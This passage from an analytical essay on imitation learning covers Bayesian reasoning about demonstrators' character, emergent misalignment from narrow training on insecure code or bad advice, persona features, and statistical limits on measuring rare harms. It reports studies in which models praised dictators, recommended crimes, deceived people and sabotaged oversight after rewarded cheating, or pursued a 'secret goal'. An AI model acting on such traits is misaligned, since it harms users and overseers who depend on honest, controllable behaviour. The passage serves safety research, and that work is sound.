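In the examples so far, a filter changed behaviour only in the situations where the developer applied it. When a company copied only the top one per cent of financial reports, its imitator wrote more fraudulent reports but gave the same medical advice. In a language model, the change may spread to other situations. Someone who writes a dishonest report is more likely than others to give dishonest advice, so a model can predict text better if it treats each demonstration as evidence about the author. Favouring a rare act can then also favour the other traits of people who tend to do it.

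### From an act to a character

Suppose 1 per cent of programmers are saboteurs, who hide a security flaw in half of their programs. The other 99 per cent are conscientious and leave a flaw by accident in one program in 200. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the author of a flawed program is a saboteur:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a saboteur writes a flaw / chance that a conscientious programmer does).

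The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the ratio in brackets is 0.5/0.005, or 100. One flawed program therefore raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50 per cent. A second flaw by the same author multiplies the odds by 100 again.

Suppose saboteurs would also give a harmful answer to a medical question 40 per cent of the time, and conscientious programmers 0.1 per cent of the time.

| Seen from this author | Probability of a saboteur | Probability of a harmful medical answer |
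|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.5% |
| One flawed program | 50% | 20% |
| Two flawed programs | 99% | 40% |

Harmful medical answers become about 80 times as common, although the developer selected only programs. The density-ratio ceiling does not detect this increase because the developer applied no filter to medical answers, so their nominal density ratio is 1.

The reason for an act affects what it implies about the person. If a teacher asks for a flawed program to use in a security class, saboteurs and conscientious programmers might each comply 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability that the programmer is a saboteur stays at 1 per cent, even if the program is identical to one written without such a request.

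### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with a program containing security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the trained model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

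Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as we would expect from the two-type example. But in that example, 6,000 flawed programs would leave almost no doubt about the author's type, whereas the model trained on insecure code without the course framing still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

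Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then repeated the experiment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o produce correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer in any field produced broad misalignment, but training on the correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

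Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The researchers rewarded a reasoning model more for inaccurate answers, without giving it any to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

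A dataset that is only partly bad can cause misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. In the earlier example, filtering for results raises fraud from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the data, which is still below both levels. However, other work has shown that much smaller amounts of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour.

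In the experiment closest to a filter for results, researchers trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more often. Rewarding undetected cheating could therefore make a model less trustworthy without making it openly malicious.

### How solid is the effect?

Later work has found the effect less regular than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow training, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, on both of the original code datasets. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on the plain insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the same code with a stated educational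 purpose. Stating a harmless purpose therefore gave no visible protection at this scale.

The resulting character can also be inconsistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bad conduct. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, which matched their behaviour. Others produced harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's description of its own character.

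Most of this training data also came from AI models instructed to answer badly, not from people. The experiments are good evidence that narrow selection can change a model's behaviour broadly, but weaker evidence about how much a filter on human recordings would change it.

### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because it was active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. It also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was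 bad, before tests of behaviour showed anything wrong.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to similar features in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

Fiction matters for a human bound because people write about characters far worse than themselves. A model trained on their writing learns to imitate the villains as well as the authors. Selecting a mildly bad act by a real person could therefore lead the model to imitate a fictional character who behaves worse than any of the demonstrators would.

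Nadaf tested two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes other behaviour. On the *inference* account, bad answers are evidence about their author, as in the example of the saboteurs. On the *accumulation* account, the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf first gave the original model identical answers, preceded by a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated fields. Blocking this shared pattern during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to a model that had not been trained on bad data made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

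Spreading the same amount of bad data over four fields also caused more broad misalignment than keeping it in one. This favours the inference account, since bad answers in several fields are better evidence of a bad character than bad answers in one. The blocking result is less decisive than it looks, because blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. All these measurements come from one model that had already been instruction-trained, so they can't show that the pattern first arose from human text.

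In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. This is hard to explain by inference from conduct, because a reader would learn nothing about an author's morals from such numbers. A filter for visible bad conduct would also let all of them through. The numbers came from an AI system, so the result is not evidence that people's traits pass through their data in the same way.

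### Post-training as a choice of character

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which includes training it to imitate example conversations and reinforcing preferred answers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this as choosing and refining one of the many characters that the model learned during its initial training. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer in that situation. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, because both fit a nineteenth-century author.

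The same reasoning suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. The developer changes the request in each training example to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. The behaviour is then evidence only that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the default assistant character. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional human types. The assistant's position along this direction is not very stable. Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations, especially emotional ones, can move a model away from the default character.

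Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour character selection explains. If it explained everything, developers could predict how a filter would generalise by asking who else behaves like the selected demonstrators. Joe Carlsmith likewise thinks that training on human text makes human-like motives more available to a model, but finds it plausible that the results will still be strange. One of his examples is a model that filled its written reasoning with the phrase "they parted illusions" while considering whether to cheat.

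### Does good conduct spread too?

Bayes' rule also implies that selecting a demonstration should favour a trustworthy character if trustworthy people are more likely than untrustworthy people to produce it. The effect should be small when both groups produce it at similar rates, and the links between good work and honesty in the previous section were mostly weak.

Wang and colleagues found that good examples can repair a misaligned model. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent after the same number of training steps. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that a similar rapid recovery was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These findings also concern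 restoring a model's earlier character, which is a different task from improving an ordinary model.

Marks and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems to a model's pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved better when the descriptions showed AI systems behaving well, and worse when they showed them behaving badly. The assistant learns that it is an AI, so descriptions of AI systems may shape its character more than examples of admirable people do.

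Values that are neither good nor bad also spread to topics left out of training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models on everyday choices between values such as individualism and collectivism. They always rewarded the same side and excluded all questions about work and family from training. The models soon chose the rewarded side on nearly every test question, including those about work and family, even when they had originally leaned the other way.

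With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Most failures occurred because they didn't recognise which answer fitted that side, and only a small share were refusals. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability. Selecting for one human value can therefore make its opposite hard to elicit in practice.

None of these experiments filtered human demonstrations for good conduct and then measured conduct elsewhere. They make it plausible that such a filter would have wider benefits, but don't show how large the benefits would be.

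### Asking for better work than any human's

A model may infer that a text's author is not human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been human grandmasters, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A model asked to continue such a game should therefore predict a computer's moves.

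Suppose AI systems write 1 per cent of documents, and a developer asks for work of a given quality.

| Quality | Human documents that reach it | AI documents that reach it | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| Excellent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| Beyond almost anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

The learned model's support includes AI authors as well as human ones, and a strict standard rules out the human authors before the AI ones. A developer who tries to imitate the best people would therefore end up predicting what an AI would do.

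Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a predicted author that is both superintelligent and hostile. A model asked for a complete solution to AI alignment might predict that such an AI was the most likely author, and then output what it predicts that AI would write to manipulate its readers. This output could be dangerous even if the model itself weren't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence. It could also happen without any such AI in the training data, because a good predictor should always give its existence some probability.

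Possible remedies include training only on older text, removing AI-written text from the data, and describing a world in which a disaster has halted AI development. Each has a weakness. Removing AI-written text fails if some gets through, or if people write what an AI has persuaded them to write. Describing a disaster helps only if the model assigns it a higher probability than the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence. The most modest remedy is for a developer to request gradually better work, stop when the results stop improving, and never request more than some conceivable group of humans could do.

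This limit is a version of the support reading, and it rests on a strong assumption, which Hubinger and colleagues accept, that text by humans, "even relatively rare/unlikely humans, is likely to be fairly safe". Later experiments with insecure code suggest that selecting rare human conduct can cause trouble well before a machine becomes the more likely author.

Evidence on whether models infer an AI author is indirect. Hubinger and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 ended its own article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but conceded that post-training might have taught it to do so. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a test in which four commercial models judged short German chat messages, some written by students and some by two of the models themselves. Those two labelled at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own messages as AI-written. Laubrock then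 examined six open models and found that their internal activity distinguished human from AI texts well, but their answers did not. On average, post-training made the answers even less accurate.

A model may therefore hold information about authorship that a developer can't get by asking. The newest models may be better at reporting it, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that they can identify a human or AI author from a single text. Neither study tested whether asking for better work makes a model behave more like a machine author, which is the step that matters most for Hubinger's argument.

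Some evidence suggests that such characters are available to a language model. When Anthropic researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, and think the goal came from fictional AI systems.

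### More uniform than people

Training can also push a model towards what is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people who rate answers tend to prefer the ones a base model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose their ratings add α × ln P(a) to an answer's score, where P(a) is its original probability. Exponential weighting with strength β then gives, for answers of equal quality,

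Q(a) ∝ P(a)^(1 + αβ).

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If 60 per cent of people would give one answer and 40 per cent another, the first answer's share rises to 77 per cent when αβ is 2 and to 88 per cent when αβ is 4.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 family, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

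| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training accounts for much of the loss of variety in the Instruct version but little in the Think version, which had first been trained to imitate answers from only two other AI models. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop remained on one programming test and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the finished models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, but were much more alike.

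The tendency may start before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, taught a base model the format of a metaphor without any examples about time, and the model then often compared time to a river. A single training example could make an already popular comparison more common. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but five to seven copies did.

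The Olmo study compared models only with their own starting points, so it can't show that they are more uniform than people. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, using requests such as telling a riddle or recommending a car. Out of ten attempts, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 meaningfully different answers and Claude 3 Opus gave 2.0. Eight people, all from the same institution, produced more variety than most of the 20 models. Those models are now old, and the result isn't universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the text they should match.

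Even when models give similar answers, those answers may not be typical of people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models and people from different cultures to rate emotions on a six-point scale. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another but 0.47 with people's.

Even a model that always gave the most common human answer would fail the typicality reading, because it would never give the less common ones. But on questions where 60 per cent of people give the most common answer, the model could cause at most 1.67 times as much hidden harm as people do.

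## Is there a workable definition between the two, and can it be checked?

The support definition does not limit how often an imitator does harm, while the typicality definition rules out most improvement on ordinary people. Developers who want some safety and some extra skill can choose among several definitions in between.

### Leaving out the rarest acts

The *effective support* is the set of acts that people take with probability above a small threshold ε. Staying within this set is the same kind of rule as the probability cut-offs in offline reinforcement learning. If ε is 1 per cent, an imitator of the delivery drivers can't impersonate the owner of a lost wallet, because only one driver in 1,000 would, but it can keep the cash every time, because about one in ten would.

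As with those cut-offs, no single act can become more than 1/ε times as common, so a threshold of 1 per cent sets the same limit on hidden harm as a top 1 per cent filter. But the threshold also excludes rare skills, so the imitator cannot use a technique that only one surgeon in 1,000 uses, however good it is.

The more finely someone sorts acts into kinds, the more the threshold excludes. If every financial report counts as its own kind, almost nothing passes, because nobody writes the same report twice. If all high-scoring reports count as one kind, the ten frauds among 10,000 recordings pass along with the 90 excellent honest reports. A threshold of 0.5 per cent would separate the two groups only if someone could recognise the frauds, in which case the harm would no longer be hidden.

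Sorting behaviour into finer kinds also leaves fewer examples of each. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with recordings from wearable motion sensors, measuring how much behaviour falls into kinds with fewer than five recordings. In one public dataset, describing only the activity gave 14 kinds, while adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. Under a still finer description, about 95 per cent of the behaviour belonged to kinds with fewer than five recordings. An imitator that needed five examples of everything it did would have to give up nearly all of that ordinary behaviour. The paper reports the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, although a sample that small leaves few diagnoses with five cases.

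### Capping how much more common an act becomes

A cap on the density ratio does not rule out any human act, but it limits good work as well as hidden harm. If one person in 1,000 can solve a problem, an imitator with a cap of 10 solves it in at most 1% of attempts.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* explains how a developer can set the fraction that a filter keeps based on how much harm they will accept. If they can accept ten times the human level of harm, the filter keeps the top 10 per cent.

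A cap on the whole trajectory is far stricter than the same cap on each act, which compounds over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the cap on the whole job is 100. If people get each step right 90 per cent of the time, independently, they complete 12 per cent of jobs without a mistake, and the cap allows the imitator to do so every time. If they get each step right only half the time, they complete about one job in a million without a mistake, and the cap allows the imitator to do so about once in 10,000 jobs. A trajectory cap therefore lets an imitator avoid occasional slips but not perform brilliantly throughout a long job.

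### Copying people someone has vetted

Another approach is to change the reference group without adjusting its rates. A company could vet people for trustworthiness using evidence unrelated to its performance score, such as references from former colleagues, and train an imitator to act at the same rates as those who pass. The imitator would then cause hidden harm at the vetted group's rate, which ought to be lower than the public's.

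Even if vetting selects the worst people, it can make harmful acts more common only by a limited factor. If the vetted people supply a fraction v of all demonstrations, an act can be at most 1/v times as common in their demonstrations as in all demonstrations. Otherwise, they would account for more cases of it than the whole population does. For example, if they supply one demonstration in 20, vetting can make a harmful act at most 20 times as common.

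Vetting also makes later filtering safer. Suppose 10,000 people each wrote one of the financial reports, and vetting passes half of them, including only one of the ten frauds. Fraud falls from 0.1 per cent of the reports to 0.02 per cent. A top 1 per cent filter then keeps 50 reports, of which at most one (2 per cent) is fraudulent. Without vetting, the filter would keep 100 reports, and up to ten (10 per cent) could be fraudulent.

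An imitator that only copies the vetted group performs no better than its members do, apart from any gains from combining their skills. The definition is also only as good as the vetting, which relies on how people behave in ordinary conditions. Vetting by intuition may be unreliable, since the panels failed to predict which traits set exceptional altruists apart.

### Cutting off the top as well as the bottom

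The demonstrations with the highest scores are the most likely to involve cheating or luck. *Band selection* drops them along with the low-scoring ones, for example by keeping only demonstrations between the 99th and the 99.9th percentile.

In the fraud example, the ten frauds make up the top 0.1 per cent, so dropping that band leaves only the 90 excellent honest reports. This works only because the frauds score highest and the company cuts in the right place. If the frauds had ranked eleventh to twentieth, dropping the same band would have discarded ten honest reports and kept every fraud, raising fraud from 10 to 11 per cent of the kept reports. If the company had dropped only the top 0.05 per cent, five frauds would have remained among the 95 kept reports.

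Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of human acts, don't usually exclude the very top of that fraction. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* concludes that it probably would, but explains that the case for doing so is plausible rather than provable. The lack of a guarantee counts against the idea because nobody can build a true quantilizer, so much of the value of studying one lies in the theorems.

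Taylor's theorem assumes that the developer knows only the average hidden harm of human behaviour. The harm could therefore lie anywhere among the acts that the filter keeps, including just below the cut. Under this assumption, removing the top-scoring acts makes things worse, because it lowers the average score and raises the largest density ratio from 100 to 111. The ratio rises because the imitator now spreads the same total probability over 0.9 per cent of human acts instead of 1 per cent.

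Excluding the highest-scoring acts helps when the developer knows more about how the score goes wrong. Suppose an act's score is its true value plus an error, and true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow the same curve for 99 acts in 100, but for the remaining act the error has a standard deviation of 10. Acts that score 3 then have an average true value of 1.5, and acts that score 4 average 1.9. At a score of 6 the average falls to 0.3, because a score that high usually comes from a very large error. The top 0.3 per cent of acts, which score about 6 or more, are barely better than average.

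If every error followed the same narrow bell curve, a higher score would always mean a higher expected value, and cutting the top-scoring acts would only lose good work. The right cutoff also depends on details that developers rarely know, such as how often wild errors occur. The best score to aim for is about 4.3 in this example, where wild errors affect one act in 100, but it would be about 5.9 if they affected one in 10,000. If the only way to score well is to do harm, as when a sales target can't be met honestly, no high-scoring band is safe.

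### The definitions compared

The table gives the largest possible increase in hidden harm, relative to people in general, assuming that hidden effects are never good. T is the number of acts in a job.

| Definition | What it forbids | Largest increase in hidden harm | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective support above ε | Every act that people take with probability ε or less | 1/ε times per act | Rare feats and rare kindness |
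| Density ratio of at most k per act | Making any single act more than k times as common | k times for one act, up to kᵀ for a whole job | Reliable success where people rarely succeed |
| Density ratio of at most k per trajectory | Making any whole course of action more than k times as common | k times | Sustained brilliance over a long job |
| Typical of a vetted group that supplies a fraction v of demonstrations | Acting at rates unlike the group's | None if the vetting works, 1/v times if it fails | Better work than the group's |
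| Band that keeps the top q but drops the top t | Everything above and below the band | 1/(q − t) times | The best honest work |

The ceiling for effective support also requires the imitator to mix the acts within each kind as people do. Otherwise, it could always choose the worst act of a kind. For the band, as for an ordinary filter, the ceiling applies to whole trajectories if the developer selects complete recordings.

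### What a clean record shows

All five definitions refer to human probabilities, which developers can estimate only from recordings. One recording of an act shows that it is within the human support, but no number of recordings can show that an act is outside it. However large the sample, an act can be possible but so rare that it would almost certainly not appear. For example, an act with a probability of one in a billion has a 99.997 per cent chance of being absent from 30,000 recordings.

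If an act never appears in the demonstrations, that puts an upper limit on its rate. If an act has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 30,000 demonstrations contain no case of some harm, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the human rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

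If the developer keeps only the top 1 per cent, the worst-case limit rises to 1 in 100. Inspecting only the 300 demonstrations that the filter kept would have given the same limit, since 3/300 is also 1 in 100, so the other 29,700 clean recordings add nothing to the worst-case guarantee. A developer who can inspect only some of the demonstrations should therefore inspect the ones that the imitator will copy. For a worst-case limit of 1 in 10,000 after filtering, the developer would need 30,000 kept demonstrations, and so three million to begin with.

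These figures assume independent recordings. If 100 people supplied 300 recordings each, and the harmful acts come from a few people who commit them habitually, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 30,000. The upper limit on the share of such people is then about 3 per cent.

### Harms that nobody has listed

The rule of three applies to a harm that someone has thought to look for. For everything else, statisticians estimate the *missing mass*, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as the probability that a new example is not in the sample. The standard method is the *Good-Turing estimate*, the share of the sample that belongs to kinds seen exactly once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

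If an inspector sorts 30,000 demonstrations into kinds of conduct and finds 60 kinds with a single example, the chance that the next demonstration will show a new kind is about 60 in 30,000, or 0.2 per cent. Only those 60 demonstrations show a kind that is missing from the other 29,999, so their share estimates how often a new demonstration would show an unseen kind. When no two acts are identical, a method in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) counts an act as new if no recorded act is near it.

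Software testing has a similar problem when a long run of automated tests produces no crash. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the probability that the next test input will make the program do something it hasn't done before. A first crash would be new behaviour, so this probability is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

The estimate is too coarse for very rare harms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. With 30,000 demonstrations, that is a typical error of up to 0.45 percentage points, more than twice the estimate of 0.2 per cent. Reducing that error to 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000, would take about 60 million demonstrations. Many real distributions give smaller errors, but a developer can't assume that theirs does. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite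 urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no method can estimate the missing mass accurately, in relative terms, for every possible distribution.

Good-Turing also estimates only the total missing mass, so a missing mass of 0.2 per cent might consist of thousands of harmless oddities or include one serious crime.

If developers check the figure repeatedly and stop testing once it looks good, an ordinary 95 per cent limit is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the developer stops. The method resembles a series of bets against the claim that new failures are still common. Each session without a new failure wins money, and once the winnings are large enough, the claim is no longer credible.

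Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure. Using a cheaper automated labeller with occasional audits reduced the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Most safety claims involve rates far below 10 per cent. If the mix of tasks differs between testing and deployment, they also require the developer to know how much more common each task becomes, and to cap that ratio.

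### Can a judge tell it from a person?

Instead of counting particular acts, a developer could test whether anyone can distinguish the imitator from people. A judge sees one record, which comes from a person or the imitator with equal chance, and guesses which. If D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the best possible judge is right with probability

1/2 + D/2.

The table applies this formula to single episodes and assumes a judge who knows both distributions exactly.

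| Imitator | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect copy of people | 50% |
| Does something no person would do once in 10,000 episodes, otherwise perfect | 50.005% |
| Commits fraud in 1% of episodes instead of 0.1%, otherwise perfect | 50.45% |
| Copies only the top 1% of demonstrations | 99.5% |

The test is therefore very good at detecting consistent excellence, even when that excellence is harmless, but very bad at detecting rare harm. Passing shows only that an imitator is close to people in total variation, which doesn't limit its density ratios.

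To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tenfold increase in fraud from the judge's overall accuracy, a developer would need nearly 100,000 guesses. Counting frauds directly would need only about 1,000 episodes from people and 1,000 from the imitator. Longer records also help. If frauds occur independently, 1,000 reports from the imitator contain about ten frauds and 1,000 from people contain about one, so a judge who sees all 1,000 reports from one source together can name the source correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. But both methods require someone who can recognise fraud, and a judge who only counted email sign-offs would likewise miss the message coded in their order.

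The result also applies only to the situations in the test. If no fire alarm rings during the test, the nurse and the imitator that would abandon the patients look the same. Pal and colleagues similarly point out that a test comparing training data with deployment data can correctly find no difference even though both samples contain too few rare situations to show how the system handles them.

### Estimating what a model almost never does

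A developer can run an imitator far more often than they can record people, so the imitator's output rates are easier to measure than people's. But plain sampling still fails for very rare outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when an output's probability is far below 1/n for n samples, the estimate is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

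*Importance sampling* avoids this problem by making the rare output more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its density ratio, the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the unsafe version's. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and their average ratio is 1 in 5,000, the original model's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

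Their results also show how much a short test misses. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 per cent.

Wording also mattered. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 1.5 in 1,000 chance for a paraphrase with much the same meaning, so a figure for one wording is a poor guide to deployment. Nobody can confirm the lower figure by plain sampling, and the comparison samples, at 10,000 per request, are unreliable even at much higher rates. The method also needs access to the model's internals and an AI judge that recognises harm. The models tested were small,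 and none was designed to reason at length before answering.

For probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the evidence comes from much smaller models. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a given word or word fragment the model's top choice. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the true probabilities came from more than four billion runs. Importance sampling did best, ahead of a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity. But before comparing the methods, the researchers adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

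Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, fixed an error in the extrapolation code and repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. Extrapolation avoided this but tended to overestimate. They also tried splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as splitting a one-in-a-billion event into nine successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more.

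The remaining errors are large. Depending on the model and the type of input, one standard deviation of error was a factor of about 4 to 63 for extrapolation and 5 to more than 1,000 for splitting. Repeated runs gave nearly the same answers, so averaging them would not help much. The choice between the methods depends on which mistake is worse, and a developer worried about catastrophe may prefer the one that overestimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic rather than a certificate of safety. They tested it only on models with one to four layers and for single words or fragments.

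Another approach uses a small test to forecast the worst case in a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful output. They then fitted a line through the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of this kind, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

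None of these methods works for the human side of the comparison, because a developer can alter a model to make its rare acts common but has only recordings of people. Suppose 30,000 human recordings contain no case of some harm, and careful estimation shows that the imitator causes it three times in 10,000. By the rule of three, the human rate is at most 1 in 10,000, so the density ratio is at least 3. The ratio could also be a million, or infinite if no person would ever cause the harm. Testing can therefore show that an imitator exceeds a cap on this ratio, but it can't show that the imitator stays within the cap for acts missing from the human recordings. Selecting complete recordings guarantees the cap for the training data, but not for any behavior the trained model adds.
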